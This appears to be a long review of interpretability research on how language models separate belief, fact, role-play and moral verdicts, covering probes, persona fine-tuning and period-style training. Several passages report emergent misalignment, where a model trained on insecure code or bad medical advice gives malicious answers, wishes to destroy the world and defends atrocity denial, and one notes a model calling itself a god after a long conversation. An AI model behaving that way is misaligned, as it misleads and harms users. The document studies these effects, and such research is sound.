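
Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave a model prompts in which a person's belief conflicts with reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then had to complete "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They searched for small groups of directions in the hidden states that would change the answer in a chosen way when copied from one prompt to another.

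One such group controlled the colour. The researchers found it using questions about belief, but it also changed answers about reality, at roughly 90% of its full effect. They call it a value slot, and it seems to hold a colour regardless of whose colour it is.

The researchers found the distinction between Anna's belief and reality at the end of the question, in what they call routers. When they copied in a router from a prompt about a different object in a different colour, the answer switched from red to blue, Anna's colour in the current prompt, and never to the colour in the other prompt. Belief and reality had separate routers, and each produced at most 28% of the other's effect. In one model, removing the router that matched the question cut correct answers from 96% to 0% for belief and from 100% to 2% for reality, while removing random directions had almost no effect. For facts, these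 results come close to a double dissociation between belief and reality.

A linear probe at the colour word also classified, with perfect accuracy, whether the word was in the belief clause or the reality clause. But the directions that controlled the colour at that word did not differ between the two clauses. An experimenter relying on the probe would have looked for the separation in the wrong place.

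This complicates the test for separate states. Suppose approval also has a shared slot, and an experimenter edits it at the words "approved of". Reports of the mill owners' attitude and the model's own verdict could then change together, as the one-signal hypothesis predicts, even though the model keeps the two apart when it selects an answer. The experimenter would also need to make edits at the end of the question. When the prompt was just "The cup is", with no mention of Anna or reality, models mostly gave the real colour. "Child labour is" also names nobody, but it is not known whether models default to a verdict there or to some group's approval.

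The companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), extends the work to paintings, dreams, hypotheticals and the past. In three model families, directions that selected the value in one context also worked in the others, at 71 to 89% of full control after adjusting for chance. For "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", models reused the value slot but had a different router from the one for Alice's present belief. A model that can tell a past belief from a present one might also be able to tell past approval from present approval.

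Another experiment in the companion paper bears on Hare's inverted-commas use of moral words. The researchers gave a small model a rule for passing objects to Anna or Ben by colour. Editing one group of directions always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who received the object. Editing a second group always changed the recipient and changed the reported colour 32% of the time. The two effects were less separate in another model. So if an edit changed the label "wrong" without changing the model's advice, that alone wouldn't show that the label was hollow, since the same gap between what a model reports and what it does can appear even for colour.

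### Binding a practice, a group and an approval

The lookback mechanism might handle some moral reports with little change. In "Mill owners approved of child labour; reformers condemned it", a group replaces Carla, a practice replaces the cup, and an attitude replaces the coffee. An experimenter could repeat the experiment that produced "beer" with invented groups and practices, so that the model has nothing to recall about them. That experiment depended on having four different drinks. If the only attitudes were "approved" and "condemned", a copied attitude and a copied order mark could give the same answer, so the test would need more attitudes, such as "required", "tolerated", "mocked" and "banned".

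Real groups are harder because a question about mill owners in 1830 usually doesn't state their attitude, so the model has to draw it from its training instead of from an earlier word in the text. The model would need to mark both the group and the date. It would also need some way to represent a divided group, since "most owners approved, some objected" doesn't fit in one word as "coffee" does. People also belong to several groups at once, so for a Quaker mill owner, the model would have to combine two attitudes or choose between them.

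The visibility lookback has no obvious moral counterpart. In 99% of cases in Steele and colleagues' experiments, changing which painter an observer saw changed the belief that the model attributed to the observer. Characters in these stories hold false beliefs because they missed something. But a mill owner and a reformer could watch the same child working, agree on every fact, and still disagree about whether the work was acceptable. To predict their attitudes, a model would need information about their interests and principles, and it isn't clear that the circuits that track who saw what would help.

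A further problem is that a prompt cannot easily stipulate a moral verdict. Steele and colleagues supplied the truth in the prompt ("In reality the cup is red"). A writer can make a fictional cup red by saying so, but "in reality child labour is fine" reads as another opinion. Philosophers call readers' unwillingness to accept such moral claims, even in fiction, imaginative resistance. A moral experiment would therefore have to compare an attitude from the prompt with a verdict from the model's training, and this difference in source alone might place the two in different parts of the model.

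### When the believer is the user

The experiments above use tiny stories. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests whether models handle belief, knowledge and fact correctly in ordinary questions. The researchers built its 13 tasks from 1,000 true and false sentences that they checked against reference works. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2025), tested 24 models on 13,000 questions.

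The models did badly when users described their own false beliefs. GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2% of users' true beliefs but only 64.4% of their false ones, and DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth and doesn't answer the question.

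Newer models had little difficulty with a third person's false beliefs. On statements such as "Mary believes that…", their accuracy fell by only 1.6% when the belief was false, compared with 15.5% for older models, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). Dolan's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (2025) gives the newer models' accuracy on false beliefs as 95% for third persons and 62.6% for users. A model that can report Mary's mistake evidently can keep a belief apart from a fact. The failures with users more likely occur because assistants learn to correct people, and give the correction instead of the answer.

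The same thing could easily happen with morals. If a user writes "I believe child labour is fine; what do I believe about it?", the model might respond by condemning child labour, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model cannot represent an approval it doesn't share. Questions about named third parties are less likely to lead to this mistake.

These scores are for models from 2025 and earlier, and later models have improved on other belief tests. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* (2026) retests a benchmark that asks about the same belief in several ways. When every version has to be right, GPT-5.5 scores 67.4, compared with 12.3 for the best model in 2023 and 87.5 for people. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which leading models often pass short Sally–Anne tests but do worse than people on harder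 ones. Models still do better when asked what one person believes than when asked to list everyone who knows something. An experimenter who wants a model's estimate of who approved of a practice should therefore ask about individual people and also ask for a full list.

### Four criteria for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2025), sets out four criteria for calling a state found by a probe a belief. Accuracy requires the state to match the truth on subjects the model knows about. Coherence requires the state to treat related statements consistently, so that "the cup is red" and "the cup is not red" don't both count as believed. Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, such as geography and medicine. Use requires the state to affect what the model does.

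Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied these criteria to probes on hidden states and on single attention heads. Large models scored well on accuracy, and pushing hidden states along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which meets the use criterion. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard think they support attributing beliefs to models on some undemanding philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by what it does.

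All the criteria except accuracy transfer fairly easily to moral verdicts. A verdict state should not score child labour as both wrong and acceptable, it should work for lying as well as for factory work, and editing it should change the model's advice.

### The missing answer key

Every study in this section could mark the "own" side of the comparison. In Noor's story, the text establishes what is in the pitcher. KaBLE relies on reference works, and truth probes on models that play historical characters rely on present-day knowledge. Because the right answer doesn't depend on what anybody in the test believes, researchers can find plenty of false statements that many people accept.

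Attributed approval can have an answer key of this kind. Surveys record what Americans or Nigerians say about a practice today, and pamphlets, petitions and votes provide evidence for 1830, though they overrepresent people who could write or vote. The methods for reading Noor's belief should carry over fairly directly to attributed approval.

There is no such answer key for the model's own verdict. On discordant items, such as child labour in 1830 or perhaps factory farming now, someone has to decide which practices to label "wrong". If annotators decide, the labels record their disapproval, and a probe that learns the labels perfectly may have found only that disapproval. Even if the labels are correct in the way the reference works are, as a moral realist might argue, the probe would score equally well whether it had found wrongness or the annotators' opinion of it.

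Experimenters can instead use the model's own repeated answers as labels. This avoids importing the annotators' opinions directly, but a high score then shows only that the probe can predict the model's answers, not whether those answers are right or where they came from. The other three criteria can't make up for this, because the approval of a single group, such as a company's annotators, could be coherent, uniform across subjects and in constant use. A model that had adopted that group's approval as its default would pass all three.

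## Experiments in which present-day models speak as people of the past

A language model can report what a mill owner thought or speak as the mill owner. When it speaks as him, it gives "child labour is acceptable" as its own answer, without adding "he thought". Its hidden states might still encode its usual judgement that child labour is wrong, or playing the role might replace that judgement.

The closest experiment, by Sturgeon and colleagues in June 2026, concerns facts. They asked whether a model playing a historical character represents the claims it makes in that role as true. For example, a model speaking as Charles Darwin may assert that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists no longer believe exists.

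### Fifteen characters and their mistakes

Ten of the characters are real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Machiavelli and Richard Nixon. The other five are types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a radio engineer of the 1930s. For each character, a present-day model wrote 120 statements in each of several categories, half about the character's own field and half about general beliefs of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin:

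| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Era-believed: the luminiferous aether transmits light | Era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift |

The main comparison is between false statements that people of the era believed and false statements that they didn't. If a truth probe scores the two kinds differently once the model is in character, the difference can't come from their truth, since all of the statements are false.

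The team used four methods to put the models in character. The lightest was a prompt that described the character's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge. Another gave the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life without naming the character. A third, persona fine-tuning, trained the model on 300 answers written in character, to questions such as which smell brings back memories. The heaviest, Open Character Training, started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The team trained the model to prefer answers that fitted this description over its usual ones, then trained it further on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

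Most of these methods worked, at least on the surface. Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in the study, identified itself as the character in 100% of its answers to questions such as "who are you?" after the descriptive prompt, and in 98% after persona fine-tuning. The figure was only 50% with 32 biographical facts, because the model often failed to recognise the more obscure characters.

### Emergent misalignment as a comparison

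The team also tested models without assigning them a role. Early in 2025, a group supervised by Owain Evans trained a model to write insecure code and found that it sometimes gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. When asked for a wish, it answered with one to destroy the world. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes the finding and the research that followed.

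The effect disappeared when the prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes. One explanation is that a helpful assistant would not write such code without a good reason, so training on it pushes the model towards a character who would. OpenAI found some support for this in a pattern of internal activity, a "toxic persona", that was common in misaligned models and rare in ordinary ones.

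Sturgeon and colleagues made their misaligned version of Llama by training the model on bad medical advice. This version gave misaligned answers to 6% of a set of open-ended questions. They then tested it on false statements in 13 categories, including Holocaust denial, praise for the perpetrators of atrocities, conspiracy theories and ordinary factual errors.

### How far the truth readings moved

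The researchers scaled their truth probe so that its average reading was 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones. Training can change the direction along which a model represents truth, so they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. They also ran two behavioural tests. In one, they wrote a false claim as the model's own statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often the model maintained the claim. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned as if the claim were true.

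| Llama 3.3 70B after | Movement towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Training on bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The figures for movement aren't strictly comparable. The +0.05 is the rise in era-believed statements, which reached 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the character accepted. The +0.124 is how much further era-believed statements moved than era-false ones in layer 30. In layer 56, this gap was +0.201 after Open Character Training and close to zero after persona fine-tuning. The +0.28 is an average for only two categories, atrocity denial and praise for those responsible. The order of the three is probably right, but the figures don't show that misalignment training moved the model "five times as far" as persona fine-tuning.

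The 56% also requires careful interpretation because it covers all 13 categories. The misaligned model defended even harmless factual errors at high rates, so part of the 56% reflects a general tendency to defend claims. But it defended true statements only 35% of the time, so that tendency can't be the whole explanation.

Persona fine-tuning had the opposite result. The model defended true statements from the character's era 65% of the time, statements believed then but since rejected 14% of the time, and statements considered false even then 0.5% of the time. When challenged about the aether, the model playing Darwin stayed in character but withdrew the claim, saying that the question was "quite beyond my competence".

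Even light role-play affected the truth probe's scores. With only the descriptive prompt, the uncalibrated score in layer 30 fell by 1.88 for era-false statements but by 0.91 for era-believed ones. It therefore fell less for the character's mistakes than for other falsehoods, though the mistakes didn't become "true". Part of this difference may be a reaction to old biographies in general. With facts about the wrong characters, the difference in Llama was still 0.67, compared with 0.88 for the right ones. In Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model, only the right character's facts produced the difference.

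### Playing a part and adopting an outlook

These results suggest a way to tell a model that plays a period role from one that has adopted the period's outlook. A model that is only playing will assert that the aether exists, but it will back down when challenged, reason from modern physics, and keep the claim near "false" in its hidden states. A model that has adopted the outlook would defend the claim, reason from it, and represent it as closer to "true". Adoption comes in degrees, and Open Character Training produced it in part. The trained model defended its character's errors and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

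Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning directs the model to a character it already contains, while misalignment training changes its worldview. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. They trained Llama to be the mathematician Ada Lovelace on 7,049 examples, as many as the misaligned model had received. Her era's false beliefs moved by +0.17, and the model defended 3% of them. For a misaligned model trained the same way, the figures were +0.44 and 46%.

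But the "toxic persona" finding makes this contrast less clear, because it suggests that the misaligned model is playing a character too. The misaligned model may differ only in having no other character to return to. A model told to be Darwin also has plenty of evidence from its prompt that Darwin is a role, whereas the medical examples contained no such evidence.

In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers trained Qwen3-32B on documents stating that "Qwen3", the model's own character, believes a certain claim even though the claim is false. The model then acted to a moderate degree as if the claim were true when the error was harmless, and much less so when it could hurt the user. When the same information was only in the prompt, the model didn't act on it at all. Training on documents that say an assistant approves of a practice, even though the practice is wrong,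 might similarly shift the assistant's moral advice towards approval.

These tests would need some changes to work for moral questions. "Many experts disagree" is a good reason to doubt the aether, but it isn't clear who counts as an expert on child labour, and a mill owner character who backs down may just be polite. It would be more informative to ask the model in character whether the mill should hire a seven-year-old, then ask it in its normal voice for advice on a present-day factory. If the role had replaced the model's own verdict, the advice should change too.

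### A direction for what the era believed

The finding closest to the question of era-relative approval is in an appendix. The team trained a probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to that of the truth probe, with a cosine of −0.003.

The truth probe barely distinguished the two kinds of falsehood, with average scores of −1.10 for era-believed statements and −0.97 for era-false ones, compared with +0.41 for era-true ones. So Llama's hidden states contain information about which falsehoods a past era accepted, but almost all of it lies outside the truth direction. If the model had only one signal for "accepted as true", the truth probe should have scored era-believed statements well above era-false ones.

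The comparison also avoids overlapping labels, which can make two separate directions look almost the same. Every statement on both sides is false, so the era probe can't do well by detecting truth, and the labels don't push its direction towards the truth direction.

A right angle is weak evidence by itself, though, because hidden states in a model of this size contain thousands of numbers, and almost any two unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular. The researchers put the typical cosine between random directions at about 0.023. The result shows that the era probe detects something other than truth, but it doesn't show that the probe detects what people of the era believed.

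The probe could be responding to the type of statement. The instructions specified superseded theories, wrong medical ideas and outdated assumptions for the era-believed statements, and invented historical events, errors in the character's own subject and already debunked misconceptions for the era-false ones. The two sets shared topics, but a probe might still learn to distinguish an old theory from a made-up event. Elsewhere in the appendices, Sturgeon and colleagues themselves call this the "era-topic" direction.

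An experimenter could test whether a probe tracks what an era believed or detects old theories by keeping the sentence the same and changing the era. "The Sun orbits the Earth" was considered false in Darwin's time, but most Athenians in the time of Thucydides would have accepted it. A probe for the era's beliefs should give different readings when the model plays Darwin and when it plays Thucydides, whereas a probe that detects old theories should give the same reading for both. The experimenter could also edit the probe's direction and look for a double dissociation.

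The researchers worried that Open Character Training had moved era-believed statements along the era direction and that the retrained truth probe had mistakenly picked this up. To check, they removed the era direction from the hidden states and measured again. This left 61% of the gap in Llama and 78% in Qwen, so most of the movement was along something closer to truth.

The same design would work for moral practices. An experimenter could collect two sets of practices that the model condemns. One set would contain practices that mill owners in 1830 approved of, such as hiring six-year-olds, and the other would contain practices that they also condemned, such as poisoning a rival. Since the model condemns both sets, a probe that separates them would be picking up something about the owners' approval. The experimenter could then compare the probe's direction with a direction for the model's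 own verdict, found from other examples.

### How many of the statements are moral

There are 1,800 era-believed statements across the 15 characters. The appendices don't include a count of the moral ones, but there are probably few, because the instructions required claims that are objectively false by scientific or historical consensus, and excluded religious claims, aesthetic opinions and anything still debatable. One of the four kinds of example allowed was "social/philosophical assumptions since overturned". An assumption about women's intellect could qualify, but as a factual error. A statement such as "it is right to employ children in mills" fits the instructions badly, and the truth probe was trained on factual statements anyway.

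Moral statements are easier to find in the misalignment tests, where the categories include crime, violence, betrayal and kindness, with 200 pairs of statements each. One set, the moral controls, includes the claim that torturing animals for entertainment is morally acceptable. These moved less than the atrocity claims in Llama:

| False or misaligned statements about | Movement towards "true" in Llama |
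|---|---|
| Denial of historical atrocities | +0.29 |
| Praise for those responsible for atrocities | +0.27 |
| Betrayal | +0.13 |
| Kindness to others | +0.12 |
| Crime | +0.07 |
| Moral controls, such as torture | +0.05 |
| Violence | +0.03 |
| Ordinary facts | +0.01 |

The atrocity claims may have moved most because they mix fact with evaluation. "Stalin saved the Soviet Union" is partly a claim about history, which a truth probe can classify like any other factual claim. The pattern isn't the same in every model, however. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the moral controls rose by 0.18 and the crime statements by 0.21.

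None of these statements is tied to a historical period. The researchers also labelled the morally better statement in each pair "true", so the probe's target mixes truth with present-day approval. The results show that training can change how a model interprets moral claims, but they can't show whether the model separates an era's approval from its own moral judgment.

### Opposite day

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, January 2026) reports much less stable representations. The team, at Google DeepMind, gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model, yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They supplied each answer in turn and trained a probe on the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No" to tell right answers from wrong ones.

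They summarised the results with a margin, which adds up the difference between the probe's scores for the right answer *a*⁺ and the wrong answer *a*⁻ over all questions *q*:

margin = Σ [score(*q*, *a*⁺) − score(*q*, *a*⁻)]

If the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative total means the probe now classifies wrong answers as factual and right ones as non-factual.

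The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer to every question. After this instruction and two examples, the margin for factual questions turned negative. They repeated the test with an "ethics" direction, which they had found using yes-or-no questions about ethics, and its margin turned negative too. The same thing happened in Qwen3 14B.

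Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the direction may track the answer the model is supposed to give. This is a more modest claim than that the model's moral verdicts depend on who is asking and under what rules. Assistant training rewards factual and ethical answers, so in normal conversations the ethical answer is also the expected one. A probe trained only on normal conversations could learn either property and score equally well.

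On opposite day, the ethical answer to whether it is acceptable to torture animals for fun is still "No", but the expected answer is "Yes". A direction for ethics should keep favouring "No", but this one switched to "Yes", as a direction for the expected answer should. The model could still represent the ethical answer elsewhere in its hidden states, since it has to work out the normal answer in some form before it can reverse it.

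The team dealt with this problem for factuality by training a new probe on normal and opposite-day prompts together, so that it had to find something that stayed the same in both. They didn't do this for ethics, and the study doesn't show whether a more stable ethics direction exists. It would be worth looking for one, since the method needs only the same questions under an extra prompt.

The same confusion could arise with period roles. If a model is playing a mill owner, the expected answer to "Is it acceptable to hire six-year-olds?" is "Yes". A verdict probe trained on the assistant's normal answers might flip, and an experimenter might take this as proof that the model has a single approval signal. Including opposite-day prompts in the probe's training would at least rule out the change in expected answer as the cause of the flip.

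### Conversations that turn facts around

Context also affected the improved factuality probe. Lampinen and colleagues replayed written conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model talks about its own consciousness; in another, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for general science questions, but the margin became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

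The model's answers changed along with the readings. After that conversation, its accuracy on questions about chakras dropped from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. A conversation that Gemma had produced itself had much the same effect as one written for it. When the researchers scripted an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and one denying it, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

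Stories had far less effect. The readings hardly changed after a long science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun. In experiments on old texts, quoting a mill owner's pamphlet to a model may therefore change the readings less than having the model answer as the mill owner.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play rather than as changes in what the model knows. One extra exchange, in which the model reviewed the chakra conversation and criticised its own answers, moved the readings part of the way back. But they tested only a few conversations. They also took the readings after the answer had appeared, so the readings can't show what caused it.

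In a separate test, shifting the model's hidden states along one direction just before the answer made it more inclined to say "Yes" to questions about chakras at the start, but less inclined after the chakra conversation. The effect did not reverse for questions about consciousness. Adding or removing an "approval" direction may likewise have a different effect once the model is in character, so experimenters should check the effect again at that point.

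### Why the two studies disagree

Both teams study what they call role-play, but Sturgeon and colleagues found that it mostly doesn't change truth readings, while Lampinen and colleagues found that it can reverse them. The results most likely differ because only some of the tested claims had already come up in conversation. In the Lampinen study, Gemma discussed chakras for several turns before the questions about them. In the Sturgeon study, the prompts that made Llama speak as Darwin gave his period, manner and fields of knowledge, and the fine-tuning questions were the same for every character, so most of the tested claims had probably never come up. Gemma's truth readings were also stable for general facts that hadn't come up in its conversations.

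Models also probably hold their normal answers more firmly on some topics than on others. Gemma's initial accuracy was 86% on the consciousness questions and 78% on the chakra ones, well below its 99% on general facts. Assistants seem especially prone to drift when the subject is consciousness. Understanding AI describes experiments in which conversations about AI consciousness moved models away from their default assistant character, measured along the direction in their hidden states that Lu and colleagues found for that character. When the researchers pushed the hidden states back along this direction, the models behaved like ordinary assistants again. This drift may account for some of what Lampinen and colleagues saw.

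The probes were also trained differently. Sturgeon and colleagues used plain statements outside any conversation, while Lampinen and colleagues used answers in the assistant's voice, where "factual" and "what I should say here" are hard to separate completely, even with opposite-day examples. The statement's position in the chat is less likely to matter, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved statements from the user's turn to the model's. Model size doesn't help explain the disagreement, because larger models changed more within the Gemma family, and Llama 3.3 70B is larger than any of those.

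The two accounts make different predictions about a longer conversation with Darwin. If the model defended the aether in character for ten turns, the result from Gemma suggests that the reading for the aether would change to "true", while those for Darwin's other mistakes would stay "false". If the reading for the aether also stayed "false", the difference would have to come from the models or the probes.

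Moral questions may behave more like questions about chakras than questions about the speed of sound. No reference work settles whether a contested practice such as eating meat is wrong, so a few turns in a strong voice might be enough to reverse the reading of an assistant's verdict on it. The reading for child labour could be more stable, because child labour is less contested today. If a test used only one type of practice, whether it found separate states or a single signal could depend on the type.

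### Old bird names

Training can also make a model act as if it lived in a past century, even when the training examples don't mention that century. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 208 examples in which it is asked to name a bird and gives a nineteenth-century name that people no longer use. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century on subjects unrelated to birds. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct between 1876 and 1889.

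Betley and colleagues explain this in terms of probability. A modern assistant would hardly ever answer with nothing but outdated names, and a nineteenth-century speaker might easily do so. Suppose the assistant would give such a name once in 100 answers and the old speaker once in two. After ten such answers in a row, the evidence favours the old speaker by 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, to one. (These rates are invented.)

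That doesn't explain why the change spread beyond birds. A model that is modern in general but Victorian about birds would fit the examples just as well:

P(examples | old speaker) ≈ P(examples | old speaker on birds only) ≫ P(examples | modern assistant)

The examples fit the first two equally well, so the result depends on which was more plausible before the fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 had learned from many texts by nineteenth-century writers, real and fictional, and presumably from none by people who turn Victorian only when birds come up. Betley and colleagues offer this explanation after the fact and don't claim they can predict the effects of other datasets.

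The results that Betley and colleagues highlight concern dates and technology, so they don't show whether the model's moral and social opinions also changed. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for other datasets with such effects. Their example of a question that tests for a nineteenth-century persona is "what year is it?", which reveals nothing about moral views. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning* that the effect is broad in GPT-4.1 but much weaker in open-weight models.

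The argument from probability suggests that a model that talks about the telegraph as nineteenth-century writers did should also express their opinions, but it doesn't establish which writers' opinions those would be. Betley and colleagues stress that their "persona" need not be one coherent person and could be a mixture of characters who share only a century. Asked about child labour, such a model might answer as a mill owner or as a campaigner for the Factory Acts. If it approved, the answer alone would not show whether the model had lost the modern judgement that child labour is wrong or had just stopped giving it, so the tests that Sturgeon and colleagues used on Darwin would be worth repeating on this model.

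### Period style without the period's views

Other studies have tuned present-day models on larger amounts of old writing, and the style often changes most. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) used texts from the time when astronomers placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. In one experiment, the tuned model wrote in a hedging, scholastic manner, but the share of its continuations that put the Earth at the centre fell from 3.3% to 1.9%. For a version of Qwen, that share rose from about 8% to between 14% and 16%, while the use of premodern forms of explanation more than doubled, from 31% to 65%.

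Fine-tuning on novels from different periods can also change the social content of a model's responses. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules"* (2025) fine-tuned a separate model on novels from each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s, using 593 books in all. The share of responses that portrayed women as leaders rose from 8% for the 1950s model to 22% for the 2010s model. Of these results, this comes closest to showing a change in social attitudes, but it measures what a model depicts, and a model, like a novelist, can depict a world without women in charge while objecting to it.

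Even the style isn't fully convincing. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), output from a model tuned on period prose fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from genuine historical text. Knowing about the past doesn't fix this. In *Chronologic* (2026), the recent model Kimi K3 scored 94.4 on questions about period knowledge but only 24.0 for authenticity with human judges, while a much smaller model trained on nothing written after 1930 scored 32.6. So when a present-day model speaks as a mill owner of the past, some of the wording and perhaps some of the attitude may be the model's own.

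## Probing and intervention studies of moral verdicts

When a present-day model plays a mill owner, its own attitudes may show through, so it helps to know how the model forms a verdict when it isn't playing a role. Several teams have looked for the internal states behind answers such as "mocking a crying child is wrong". Their prompts name no group or period, so the experiments mostly cover judgments about what is wrong rather than about what a particular group or period approved of.

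### A moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, using BERT, a small model from 2018 that fills in missing words. They put verbs such as "steal" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and converted each question into a list of numbers. The line along which these lists varied most accounted for about 26% of the variation, and they used a phrase's position on it as a moral score between −1 and 1. "Killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4.

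The scores correlated with people's yes-or-no answers at 0.78 for 29 students and at 0.79 for 234 people recruited online in various countries. But the researchers had picked verbs that earlier work had rated as good, bad or in between. When they picked verbs at random, the correlation was moderate at best.

The two groups disagreed about some actions. The students were evenly split on eating meat (0.0), while the online group mostly accepted it (0.8). BERT's score was −0.6, which matches neither group. That score may be an error rather than a verdict of BERT's own, because BERT also gave "helping old people" only 0.1, when both groups gave it at least 0.8. The scores correlate equally well with both groups, so the correlations don't identify whose approval the direction follows. Schramowski and colleagues wrote that the direction reflects the norms of the unknown people who produced the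 training text, not what is actually right, which amounts to assuming a default group.

### What a "moral" component might detect

Liga and colleagues began with an ambiguity in prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". A component that changes the model's answer could be responding to moral content, to any judgment of conduct, or just to the word "morally". To tell these apart, they wrote pairs of short phrases that were almost identical, except that one version was better than the other by some standard:

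| Standard | Better or worse version |
|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |

They also wrote descriptive pairs, such as a harvest after good or bad weather, in which nobody's conduct is at issue. Five annotators who didn't know the purpose of the study rated 242 pairs. The team kept the 227 pairs on which at least four agreed about which version was better and what kind of standard applied. Eighty were moral, 107 involved another norm and 40 were descriptive.

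Fourteen open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters then completed each phrase, with and without the word "morally". To score each phrase, the team added up the probabilities of 14 positive words such as "acceptable" and subtracted those of 14 negative words such as "wrong". The gap between the scores for the better and worse versions measures how strongly the model favors the better one. For example, a model that scores 0.5 for comforting the child and −0.3 for mocking the child has a gap of 0.8.

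### Ten heads for every kind of judgment

Using an earlier set of moral pairs, the team had picked out ten attention heads in each model that seemed to specialise in morality. To test them on the new pairs, they ran the worse phrase with one head's output copied from the better phrase and recorded the change in score, *e*. They did this for every head in the model and converted the changes into shares:

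share of head *h* = |*e*ₕ| ÷ (sum of |*e*| over all heads)

The conversion matters because some sets of phrases produce larger effects in almost every head. In the earlier search, the comparison phrases were about things like the weather, and 442 of the 512 heads in the smallest Llama model had significantly larger effects on moral phrases. When the comparison phrases also judged conduct and ended in "is morally", the average effect was almost the same for both sets, so the earlier result doesn't show that most of the model is devoted to morality.

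On the new pairs, the ten heads carried about the same share of the effect for moral judgments as for judgments by other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals lie within 0.8 to 1.25, the range the team had set in advance as too small a difference to count as specialisation. The heads still mattered, since even without "morally" they carried four to five times the share of ten random heads. Liga and colleagues conclude that the heads belong to a general evaluation circuit, a set of components that the model uses for every kind of good-or-bad judgment they tested.

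This circuit isn't limited to conduct either. The heads carried the same share on phrases about winning or losing a raffle as on phrases about etiquette or prudence, as long as "morally" was absent. Since nobody disapproves of the bad luck of losing a raffle, "approval signal" may be too narrow a name for what these heads carry.

A single direction also affected every kind of judgment. The team found it by averaging the hidden states for the better versions of the non-moral pairs and subtracting the average for the worse versions. Although this direction came from phrases about things like tents and party manners, adding it made all 14 models rate moral phrases more favourably too.

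Assistant training left the circuit mostly in place. The shares across heads before and after training correlated at between 0.78 and 0.96. So the circuit doesn't seem to come from annotators' comparisons of answers, though those comparisons could still change which practices a model calls bad. All the models received plain text instead of a chat, so the results describe how they finish a sentence, which only approximates an assistant's own verdict.

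### What happens without the heads

To test whether the models depend on these heads, the team replaced each head's output with the head's average output. When the prompt included "morally", this removed 23% of the gap on moral pairs and 28% of the gap on pairs about other norms.

They also tested 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark that labels short descriptions of conduct as acceptable (training an enormous dog to shake hands, for example) or unacceptable. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in average score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

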